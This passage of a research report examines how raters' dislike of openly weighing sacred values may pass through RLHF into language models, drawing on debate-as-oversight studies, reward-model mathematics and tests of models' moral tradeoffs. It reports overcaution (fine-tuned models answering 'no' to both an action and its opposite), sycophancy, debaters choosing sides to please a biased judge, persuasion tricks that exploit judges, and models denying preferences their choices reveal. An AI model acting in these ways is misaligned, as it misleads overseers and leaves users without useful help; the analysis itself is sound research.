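At p = 60% this gives 65%, but at p = 40% it gives 35%, so voting strengthens whichever way the judges already lean. In the earlier example, a judge whose penalty for weighing was λ = 2 chose the better hospital answer 27% of the time, and a majority of three such judges would choose it only 18% of the time. The experiment showed a similar pattern, in which groups where most members began with the wrong general belief reached only 41.7% after the debate, while the other groups reached 83.3%.

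Weighting votes by confidence also risks letting one outraged, certain judge overrule two who found the choice difficult, because one vote at 95% confidence can outweigh two at 45%.

Discussion after the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Other participants discussed the question with two AI models that argued opposite sides, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. Average confidence rose by about five points in both cases. Like the mock jury results described earlier, the results from these groups give no reason to expect that discussion would remove a bias most members share.

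### AI judges

The results for AI judges were less consistent. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so they had less to learn from debate than people did.

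The researchers imitated mistaken judges by instructing models to hold a false general belief. With this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers also told the models to revise the belief if given strong enough reasons, so the scores may partly reflect how each model resolved the conflict between the two instructions. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judges that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. AI models instructed to hold a taboo may therefore be poor substitutes for people who actually hold it.

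Discussion could even spread mistakes among AI judges. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that alone had the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had a wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. Copies of one model are prone to the same errors, as people from one moral community might be.

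*When does debate help a weak judge?* offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. On code and logic problems, debate clearly beat consultancy in three of five pairs of models and made little difference in the other two. In one of those two, the judge had checked for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% under debate. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero, but the judge rejected the objection because of a safeguard that the program did not contain.

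Rebuttals made little difference there, but they may matter more when developers train on the verdicts. In their maths experiments, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and let the model that had written the solution reply to its critic. With this reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge had been without it.

### Confidence after checking an answer

*Confirmation bias* studied judges who did their own research instead of relying on a debate. Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be right, saw GPT-4's answer, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final estimate. They knew that the AI was usually but not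 always right; its accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

The guidance did not help. Participants who received it got 73% right and the others got 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer from the AI system. Their confidence in its answers rose after the research even when the answers were wrong, although less than when they were right. Several participants explained that they trusted the AI system more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

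That reasoning can be sound. Suppose an answer is 75% likely to be right, and 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should become 81% confident, even if the answer is wrong. But the researchers averaged confidence over all wrong answers. Confidence would drop to zero for 30% of them and rise to 81% for the rest, giving an average of 57%. Good reasoning should therefore reduce average confidence in wrong answers. The increase suggests that participants overestimated how reliably their research would reveal a mistake.

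There were only 12 wrong answers, and they may have been unusually hard to check. Experts thought just 39% of the research questions suggested for those 12 would help a layperson find the truth. An earlier test with 192 people and a weaker model also found little benefit from simple assistance. The model alone got 75% right, while people who could chat with it got 69%. People who also saw a short argument for each option got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

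In the hospital case, a judge who believes that nobody will lose care could make the same mistake. They might search the budget, find no patient named as losing care, and become more certain, even though budgets seldom name such patients.

### Political and moral questions

The participants in these experiments judged questions with known answers. Deans-Browne and Singmann studied political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2026). They measured people's beliefs about eight claims and had them rate arguments about those claims. Beliefs affected the ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. FORRT's entry on the study lists one successful replication, from a team led by Deans-Browne. People again preferred arguments that agreed with their beliefs, but they also rated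 good arguments above inconsistent ones and appeals to authority. A low rating for an argument that compares lives may therefore reflect only disagreement with its conclusion.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people discussed a misconception with a language model for three rounds, and the model was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. If some judges associate cost-benefit reasoning with a political side they oppose, openly weighing costs and benefits could also make an accurate correction less persuasive.

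*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested debate on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, with an AI model as the judge. Before each debate, the researchers told a debater that the judge was someone likely to disagree with it, then let the debater choose a side. For example, they told a model that put duty above revenge that the judge was vindictive. The models tended to choose the side that matched the description, even though the actual judge had instructions to be objective. A debater that expects the judge to consider life priceless might choose to defend the transplant, and the judge would then never read its best case for the other patients.

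### How far style can move a verdict

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer to isolating a feature of the argument. Each of 369 people read one debate between AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story and picked a side. The stories had known culprits, and participants earned a 50-cent bonus for the right answer. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten only one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The rewritten arguments were longer, used more jargon, contained logical fallacies, or kept returning to facts the judge had learned early on. The rewritten side sometimes accused the true culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

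On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way, so ordinary differences in style would probably matter less. A debater trained against human judges might find techniques that work better.

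Their statistical model resembles the formula for judges in this report:

logit P(judge picks side A) = α + βX

Here logit means the logarithm of the odds, α is the judges' general leaning towards side A, and X is 1 if side A used the technique, −1 if side B did and 0 if neither did. β measures the advantage a technique gives, on the same scale as λ, the disadvantage from open weighing. If judges would otherwise split evenly, a shift of 8.6 percentage points corresponds to a β of about 0.35.

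This makes the invented values of λ in earlier examples look large. With λ = 2, the debater who compared the patients won 27% of the time instead of 73%. With λ = 0.35, that debater would still win 66% of the time, compared with 60% if they left the comparison out. If the penalty were as small as these effects of style, an honest debater would win less often but would not benefit from evasion in that example. It is unknown whether the real penalty is closer to 0.35 or to 2.

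### An experiment on open weighing

None of these studies varied whether an argument openly weighed a sacred value. Judges in the COVID-19 study decided whether claims about masks were true, but not whether saving lives justified closing schools. A more direct test could use the hospital debate and change only the comparison.

All judges would first read the same budget sheet, which would give the costs, the survival figures and the hospital's spending policy. In one version of the debate, one side would add an explicit comparison, for example that saving two patients matters more than saving one. Because judges would have the sheet, leaving out this comparison would not hide any facts or leave the argument without a premise. In the other version, that side would instead add a sentence of the same length repeating a fact from the sheet, because length alone might affect the verdict. The opponent's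 text would stay the same.

If the child did not receive the transplant, the money would go to other patients in half of the debates (the tragic ones) and to equipment and salaries in the other half (the taboo ones). If people react to AI arguments as they reacted to Robert, the comparison should hurt a side in the taboo debates and hurt it less, or even help it, in the tragic ones.

In some debates, the side defending the transplant should also make the comparison, for example by arguing that the hospital's promise to the child outweighs the loss to two others. If the opposing side alone compared lives, judges who disliked only its conclusion would seem to dislike the comparison itself.

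Varying which side weighs openly also reduces the number of judges needed. Suppose judges would otherwise split evenly and open weighing lowers a side's share of them by 8.6 percentage points. Comparing debates in which one side weighs with debates in which neither does would take about 520 judges per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level. Comparing debates in which one side weighs with debates in which only the other side does would double the gap to 17.2 points, so about 130 judges per group would be enough. Taboo and tragic versions of each would make four groups and roughly 520 judges in total, about as many as Carro and colleagues had. Showing that the penalty exists only in taboo debates would take about twice as many.

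After choosing a winner, each judge would answer separate questions about the side that made the comparison, or about the same side in the version without it:

- **Factual accuracy:** How likely is each of its figures to be true? Some figures would be false, and judges could check them against hospital records.
- **Validity:** If the facts and the hospital's policy are as stated, does the recommendation follow? Some arguments would contain a logical mistake.
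- **Trust:** Would the judge rely on this adviser in another case?

Judges would also say whether they agreed with the recommendation. The questions should come after the verdict, since answering them could make people more careful than usual. A questionnaire on protected values should come last or on another day, because Baron and Leshner found that people accepted fewer tradeoffs after stating their principles.

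Comparing these answers would show which judgments the reaction affects. If comparing lives lowered trust in the speaker but left verdicts unchanged, judges would be keeping that distrust out of their decisions. If it changed verdicts but not beliefs about the figures or the logic, the likely causes would be moral disagreement or dislike of the tone. If judges believed the same figures less because a side had used them to compare lives, they would probably be making the kind of factual error defined earlier.

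A test of open weighing would need more than one hospital story, because the result might depend on that story's details. Liu and colleagues used four detective stories and wrote two versions of each manipulation. The test could add debates about road safety, vaccines and disaster relief, along with routine tradeoffs such as salary against commuting time, where the penalty should be close to zero.

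## How raters' reactions enter reward models and trained behaviour

If raters do mark down responses that openly weigh tradeoffs, RLHF can pass their reaction directly to the language model. The mathematics of training a reward model, and then a language model on its scores, is well known, so we can calculate how a penalty of a given size would change the language model's behaviour.

It is harder to establish whether raters' reactions change models in practice. Researchers have found AI models that give absolute answers about some sacred values and readily accept tradeoffs on others, but few have traced those answers to a stage of training.

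### From verdicts to a reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is σ(rA − rB), where r is each answer's reward. Developers adjust the rewards until the predicted chances match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. If raters follow the simple model of the judge from the first section, a perfect fit requires

σ(rA − rB) = σ(qA − qB − λ(tA − tB))

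Since σ gives a different output for every input, the two expressions in brackets must be equal, and therefore

r = q − λt + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it has no effect. The reward now includes the penalty for weighing. If λ is 2 and the hospital answer that compares patients is one unit better than the answer that calls a child's life priceless, its reward is still one unit lower.

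The derivation assumes that the reward model can detect open weighing from the text alone, since nobody labels it. The model may instead learn to respond to something that often accompanies weighing, such as a sum of money near a mention of a child. It would then penalise comparisons between patients as heavily as comparisons between a patient and staff salaries, even if the raters had distinguished between them. If both answers in nearly every pair weigh the tradeoff, or neither does, the labels contain almost no information about λ, and the reward model may not learn the penalty.

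### From a reward to a model's answers

The language model's training then maximises the average of

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here y is an answer, π₀(y) is the probability that the model gave that answer before this stage of training, and π(y) is the probability now. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the starting point, called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. β sets its strength. The best the model can do is

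π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

which means that training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(reward gap/β). With a gap of −1 and a β of 0.5, the multiplier is exp(−2), or about 0.135. An answer that the model used to give half the time starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 0.135 to 1, which is about 12%.

The table repeats the calculation for other values. The weighing answer is always one unit better, and the model starts by giving each answer half the time.

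| Penalty λ | Raters prefer the weighing answer | Model gives it, β = 2 | Model gives it, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 62% | 88% |
| 0.35 | 66% | 58% | 79% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 38% | 12% |

When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1, the trained model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. A smaller β exaggerates raters' preferences, and a larger one weakens them. So a weak KL penalty makes the better answer more common if λ is small and nearly eliminates it if λ is large.

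A λ of 0.35 would match the effects of style that Liu and colleagues found in debates. It has a limited effect here because the weighing answer is clearly better, but a small penalty matters most when the answers are close in quality. If the two were equally good, the same λ with a β of 0.5 would cut the weighing answer's share from 50% to 33%.

These figures describe the end point of ideal training. Developers often stop earlier, and they mix preference training with other kinds, so the real shift could be much smaller.

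### How a minority of raters can decide

Raters who react strongly don't have to be a majority. Suppose that 60% of raters have a λ of 0 and 40% have a λ of 4, and that the weighing answer is again one unit better. The first group prefers it 73% of the time and the second only 5% of the time. Overall it wins

0.6 × σ(1) + 0.4 × σ(−3) ≈ 46%

of comparisons. The reward model therefore ranks it below the refusal, by about 0.17 units, although most raters have no objection to weighing. With a β of 0.5 the model would give the weighing answer 42% of the time, and with a β of 0.1 only 15%.

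The minority wins because offended raters are almost unanimous, while the other raters are less consistent. Raters without a penalty still pick the worse answer 27% of the time because a one-unit lead is easy to miss. At this lead, the ranking would reverse if about a third of raters had a λ of 4. A minority can decide only close comparisons, however. If the weighing answer were three units better, it would win 68% of comparisons even with the same 40% of raters offended.

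The same 46% would result if every rater had a moderate λ of 1.17, and the reward model can't distinguish the two cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and colleagues, treats such unrecorded differences as "hidden context" in RLHF. A reward model fitted to pooled choices works much like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often voters place them above the alternatives. It doesn't measure what most raters want or how much each group would mind losing.

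### What raters and reward models favour

Raters from different backgrounds judge charged material differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that more conservative raters were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The study concerned offensive language, not tradeoffs, but it shows that a label can depend on who assigns it.

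Raters also like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. In the hospital case, this could favour either response. An administrator who has already called the child's life priceless will find the refusal agreeable, while one who has asked how to save the most patients will probably prefer the comparison.

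Reward models can acquire a slant that nobody intended. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to favour true statements over false ones, then tested them on political statements. These models tended to score left-leaning statements higher, as did existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. So if a reward model gave low scores to arguments for openly weighing tradeoffs, that would not prove its raters disliked such weighing, because the model might have picked up the slant elsewhere.

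The usual tests of reward models would probably miss the problem. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, point out that standard benchmarks treat the majority's choice as correct and mostly cover questions with definite answers. In the example where 40% of raters are offended, 54% of votes go to the refusal, so such a benchmark would mark the reward model correct for preferring the refusal.

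A direct audit would score pairs of answers that differ only in whether they openly weigh the tradeoff, then average the differences in score. No published audit appears to have done this.

### Absolute answers about catastrophes

The first well-known examples of AI systems refusing extreme tradeoffs were screenshots that people shared in early 2023. In them, OpenAI's ChatGPT said it was wrong to utter a racial slur even if that were the only way to stop a nuclear bomb from killing millions. This evidence is anecdotal, since each screenshot showed one answer to one prompt, from a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

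Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked similar questions systematically. They had GPT-4 rate its agreement that various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), asking each question many times in new chats. GPT-4 rated harassing a woman 1 in all 50 attempts. Its average rating was 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing one person, so it rated harassing a woman as less acceptable than letting someone die. In pilot tests, it also strongly disagreed with misgendering someone to prevent the apocalypse.

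A person following an absolute rule would answer this way, but GPT-4 didn't apply the rule consistently. When Fulgu and Capraro asked it to rank the acts themselves, it ranked sacrificing a person as the worst in 18 of 20 attempts and harassment as the least bad. It made no distinction between men and women. The phrase "harass a woman" may have triggered a learned objection that had little to do with comparing harms.

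Fulgu and Capraro blamed fine-tuning, the training that turns a model of internet text into a chatbot. Their main evidence was that the gap between ratings for female and male victims depended on the kind of violence. GPT-4 rated abusing a woman at 1 and a man at 4.2, but torturing a woman at 4.25 and a man at 4.74. A general protectiveness towards women, absorbed from human writing, should have affected torture too. But they did not test a model that had not been fine-tuned.

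Two years later, *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) put the questions about abuse and torture to ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026, asking each model each question 50 times. The table gives the average ratings.

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
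| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

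Two models rejected every trade, one accepted every trade, and most of the others accepted at least some violence to avert the disaster. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the highest rating to three of the acts and nearly the lowest to the fourth. Claude Fable 5's ratings stayed slightly above the midpoint throughout, but it declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of the other questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also declined to answer only when the victim was a woman.

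The new results weaken the earlier argument about fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 objects to torturing a woman almost as strongly as to abusing one, and its gap between the sexes for torture is more than four points. At least in this model, the gap isn't confined to the forms of violence that dominate debates about gender. Bolzoni and Capraro now suggest that models may amplify a human tendency already present in their training text, since people in earlier experiments were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. They can't say why the models differ, because the companies don't disclose their training methods.

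These are tragic tradeoffs, because preventing a nuclear war saves lives. The ratings measure agreement with a conclusion, and the models gave only a number, so the results don't show whether the models would avoid weighing the options in an argument. Neither study varied the number of lives at stake. A rating of 1 looks like an absolute rule, but the model might have given the same rating if the violence would only have prevented something minor, such as a traffic jam.

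Small changes in wording can also alter such answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up. Wording probably doesn't fully explain gaps as large as GPT-5.5's, but Bolzoni and Capraro used only one wording, in English. Xu, Zhu and Yan offer some support from four other dilemmas. Across 50,400 trials, all nine models they tested treated people differently according to protected attributes, the personal characteristics that discrimination law usually covers.

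### Exchange rates that models deny having

Other researchers forced models to choose between outcomes and worked out what tradeoffs the choices implied. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected choices between pairs of outcomes from 23 models and fitted a utility, or score, to each outcome. To compare different goods, they varied the quantity N of each good X and fitted the curve

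U(N) = a ln(N) + b

with separate values of a and b for each good. Two quantities are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. For goods with the same a, that happens when

N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a)

On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The shape of the curve also implies that each additional life added less utility for the models, so that going from one life to ten added as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

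Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. A penalty for open weighing would encourage such denials, because it lowers the reward for stating a comparison without changing the preferences behind it. But the denial has simpler explanations. Developers may have trained the model to say that all people are equal, or the forced choices may reveal patterns in its training text that don't affect its ordinary answers.

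The exchange rates depend heavily on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make such choices with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above debt. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For money against human life, the ratio was 1.89, so the implied price of a life could almost double when the model switched tasks. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions when it had no context.

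These models readily put a price on life when the format requires it. This is evidence against the idea that training has left them unable to make taboo tradeoffs, but it tells us little about whether they make them unprompted. Some methods also discard refusals, which would be an important part of the result in a study of taboo tradeoffs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, which uses a similar approach to rank people, companies and countries, excludes every refusal from its calculations.

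### Kidneys, coin flips and rising stakes

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, came closest to the hospital example. They gave models 14 choices between two patients who needed the only available kidney, and compared the models' answers with those of people who had faced the same choices. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

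The models usually agreed with most people about age and drinking, favouring the younger patient and the lighter drinker. They disagreed more about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred patients with fewer of them. The models were also far more uniform, choosing against the majority between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% for people. When the researchers added an option such as flipping a coin, the models rarely took it, though people often did.

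A model that had learned to avoid weighing lives should have favoured the coin flip. But this tradeoff was tragic, setting one life against another, so any penalty for weighing them may be small. The models also had to pick from a list and didn't have to explain their choices. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have become evasive if they had been asked to weigh a kidney against money.

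*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep to their values as the stakes rise. Nine models faced 3,302 dilemmas that each grew more severe over five steps and could end with a choice about torture for a greater good. Their preference for protecting people from harm was about as strong at the end as at the start. Their support for sanctity, which covers purity and respect for the sacred, was the least stable. It weakened in most models and turned negative in some, so training had not taught these models a general rule to protect anything sacred at all costs.

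### Models that judge other models

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters, so the way one model judges can affect the rewards used to train the next. Radharapu and colleagues tested five models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas such as whether to paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis. Each model answered the questions, judged arguments for both sides, and took part in debates.

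The models often called the question debatable when answering, but were much more likely to take a side when judging, even though they could declare a tie. Judges in debates also tended to keep their first opinion whatever the debaters argued. A model can therefore sound neutral to users and still consistently reward one side when it is used to train another model.

The neutrality was partly a product of the set-up, since GPT-4o seldom stayed neutral in initial tests unless the prompt offered that option. The judges' decisions also depended on the quality and presentation of the reasoning. This might help a careful comparison of patients, but a judge that rates the comparison as cold could mark it down for presentation. Radharapu and colleagues compared opposing positions, so their results don't show whether the models penalised arguments for weighing tradeoffs.

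### Evidence that fine-tuning matters

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that chatbot training changes moral answers. It compares four models with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction more than people did, even when acting would have helped more people, and that they did so whether or not acting broke a moral rule.

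The models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model would answer "no" whether it was asked about leaving the call to help or staying on the call instead of helping. Both tendencies appeared again in a second study with reworded dilemmas and a third with everyday conflicts from Reddit.

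A hospital administrator could get equally useless advice. A model might answer no to "Should we refuse the child's transplant?" and no again to "Should we refuse the other patients' care?" Each answer alone seems to respect life, but following both would require spending the same million dollars twice. Someone who had asked only the first question might wrongly conclude that the model held a child's life sacred.

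In the final study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, one had gone through Meta's training for chatbots, and a third, called Centaur, had trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and answering "no". Maier concluded that these biases came from training the model on what its company and users considered good behaviour.

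This comparison supports the fourth link in the chain, from rewards to behaviour, better than any other study here. But chatbot training includes example answers that staff have written or approved and training to refuse dangerous requests, as well as preferences between answers. General training in caution could make a model refuse to compare lives even if no rater disliked such comparisons. The comparison also covers only one family of models.

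The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study that found preference training makes models behave less like people. The study recommends untuned models, or ones like Centaur, for simulating human behaviour. If preference training simply copied raters' own moral reactions, it should have the opposite effect. But raters may reward answers that differ from what they would do themselves, just as people who avoid taboo subjects in public may still make taboo tradeoffs in private. The result doesn't rule out a penalty for weighing such tradeoffs, but it makes a model's behaviour harder to predict from its raters' opinions.

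### Evidence for other causes

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, studied a milder conflict, between telling the truth and being kind. In one of their scenarios, someone has baked a cake that the speaker thinks deserves one star out of five, and the model chooses what the speaker would say. The researchers fitted the choices to a formula from research on polite speech:

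U = w₁ × informing + w₂ × pleasing + w₃ × appearing

The last term is the value of seeming to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. People who want to be both honest and kind often speak indirectly, such as by saying the cake was "not amazing". An AI model under similar pressure might hint at a tradeoff without stating it.

To find out where the weights come from, the researchers trained models using all eight combinations of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model had a more lasting effect than the feedback or the training method. If penalties for weighing behave like politeness, changing the raters might make less difference than the formula r = q − λt implies.

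The experiment is a weaker test of raters' influence than it appears. Both starting models, from the Llama and Qwen families, had already gone through their companies' instruction training, so the lasting differences between them may partly reflect earlier feedback. One of the two training methods scored every answer with the same existing reward model, whichever feedback set the researchers used. One set of feedback came from AI models instead of people. A white lie about a cake is also a routine tradeoff, for which λ should be close to zero anyway.

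Mazeika and colleagues also suspect that the original training text plays a role. They found that models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable, which they attribute to overlap in that text. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had models rate how wrong 116 minor offences were. The more capable models from each company differed more from the average American, giving more weight to harm, fairness and liberty, and less to loyalty and authority. Models from the same company resembled each other, which suggests that company training matters, but Kirgis could not tell which stage was responsible.

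Developers' written rules are another plausible reason a model refuses certain comparisons. A company may decide that its model should not rank people by nationality or recommend violence, then write example answers that follow these rules or have an AI model score answers against them. The trained model would then refuse such comparisons even if no rater had ever objected to one. The company may also include the rules in its guidelines for raters. Raters would then penalize answers that break the rules, but the penalty would reflect company policy rather than their own outrage.

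The explanations make different predictions, and more than one of them could be true.

| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Raters dislike open weighing | Models weigh more openly after training on raters with a low λ |
| Developers' written rules | New rules change the behaviour while the raters stay the same |
| Original training text | The model avoids weighing before any fine-tuning |
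| A general habit of saying no | The model rejects both an action and its opposite |

Good evidence shows that the right training can change how models handle tradeoffs. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned models on a small number of human decisions about kidney allocation, which brought the models' choices closer to people's and made them more likely to express indecision. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly and raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. Both experiments trained the models directly on the choices, whereas in RLHF a rater's dislike of weighing tradeoffs would first have to be captured by a reward model that learns imperfectly from thousands of mixed preferences.

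A direct test would hold everything constant except the raters. Researchers could recruit one group with many protected values and one with few, and have both compare the same pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair would give the same recommendation. The researchers would then fit a reward model to each group's choices, train two copies of one language model, using one reward model for each, and count how often each copy weighed new tradeoffs openly.

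If the first group had a λ of 2 and the second a λ of 0, and weighing added one unit of quality, the earlier calculation with a β of 0.5 predicts that the first group's copy would give the weighing answer 12% of the time and the second group's copy 88% of the time. A much smaller difference would suggest that the reward models had failed to learn the penalty, that the raters' λ was small, or that the model's earlier training mattered more. Checking the raters' choices and the reward models' scores separately would distinguish these explanations.

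## Ways to reduce the distortion

Developers could try to soften judges' reaction to arguments that openly weigh tradeoffs, keep that reaction from changing their verdicts, or limit how much those verdicts shape rewards. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from jurors, consumers and forecasters, so it is only a rough guide to how the remedies would work with people who judge AI answers.

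### Presenting the tradeoff as lives against lives

The wording of a tradeoff can weaken the judge's initial reaction, the first link in the chain. According to Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, people who are outraged by a taboo tradeoff often accept it once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. An AI system could recommend against the child's transplant in either of these ways:

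- The transplant costs $1,000,000, which is too much to spend on one child.
- The hospital can save this child or two other patients. It should save the two, knowing that the child will die.

If the money would pay for life-saving care, the second version is also more informative, because the first leaves out how the hospital would spend the money. The rewording changes λ in the formula for the judge. If λ fell from 2 to −0.5, the better answer's chance of winning would rise from 27% to 82%.

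The evidence for such large effects is weaker than it looks. In Tetlock's research on organ markets, described earlier, about 40% of firm opponents relented once the experimenter had met their objections. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues treat this as a successful reframing in *Attending to Moral Values*. But the experimenter had changed the policy as well as its description, so someone worried about exploitation had less reason to object.

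In *From the Commercial to the Communal*, McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012) studied how churches and drug companies justify commercial behaviour. Students found rebranding less acceptable for a church than for a credit union (3.47 against 5.53), but approved of free child care at both. Justifications that appealed to the community's needs reduced people's distress, particularly when people weren't paying close attention to the organisation's motives. When people were alert to attempts at persuasion, these justifications worked less well and openly commercial ones worked better. Judges who know that an AI system is trying to win their approval may be similarly alert, and in a debate the opponent can alert them.

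### When reframing hides a bad tradeoff

Reframing can also make people accept a tradeoff that they should reject. The public was outraged when the Clinton administration let major campaign donors stay overnight in the White House's Lincoln bedroom. McGraw and his co-authors, citing McGraw and Tetlock's *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges* (2005), report that the administration defended such favours effectively by presenting them as friends returning favours to friends, even though the donors had still paid.

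A hospital director who wanted to spend the million dollars on a grander lobby could try a similar reframing. The director might argue that the lobby would impress donors whose gifts would save lives, so the choice is really between one child and many future patients. Suppose this argument is one unit worse than the case for the transplant. If the reframing moved λ from 2 to −0.5, the argument would win 38% of the time instead of 5%. With no penalty it would win 27% of the time, so the reframing would more than correct for the judge's dislike of weighing.

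The safeguard is for a judge to treat the reframing as a factual claim and ask which patients the money would save, how many there are, and what evidence connects the spending to their survival. If the money would go to equipment and salaries, an answer that calls the choice tragic should include an estimate of how many lives better staffing would save.

A rater's verdict can also depend on the cases they have just read. Iliev and his co-authors gave two groups the same nine dilemmas about causing harm for a greater good, in opposite orders. Those who began with vividly described harms were more willing to accept harm in the later dilemmas, and those who began with very large benefits were less willing. After a case about a thousand lives, a rater may feel that saving two patients instead of one is too small a benefit to justify a hospital refusing a child. Developers can shuffle the order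 for each rater, which turns a shared bias into random error.

### Telling judges what is at stake

Judges may also react less strongly to a tradeoff if they know what would be lost by refusing it. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015), in *Sacred Values?*, surveyed 3,417 people in the United States about paying organ donors or their families. Some first read a text of about 500 words on the organ shortage and possible remedies, including studies of what payment might achieve. Support for payment was 72% among those who read the text and 52% among those who did not.

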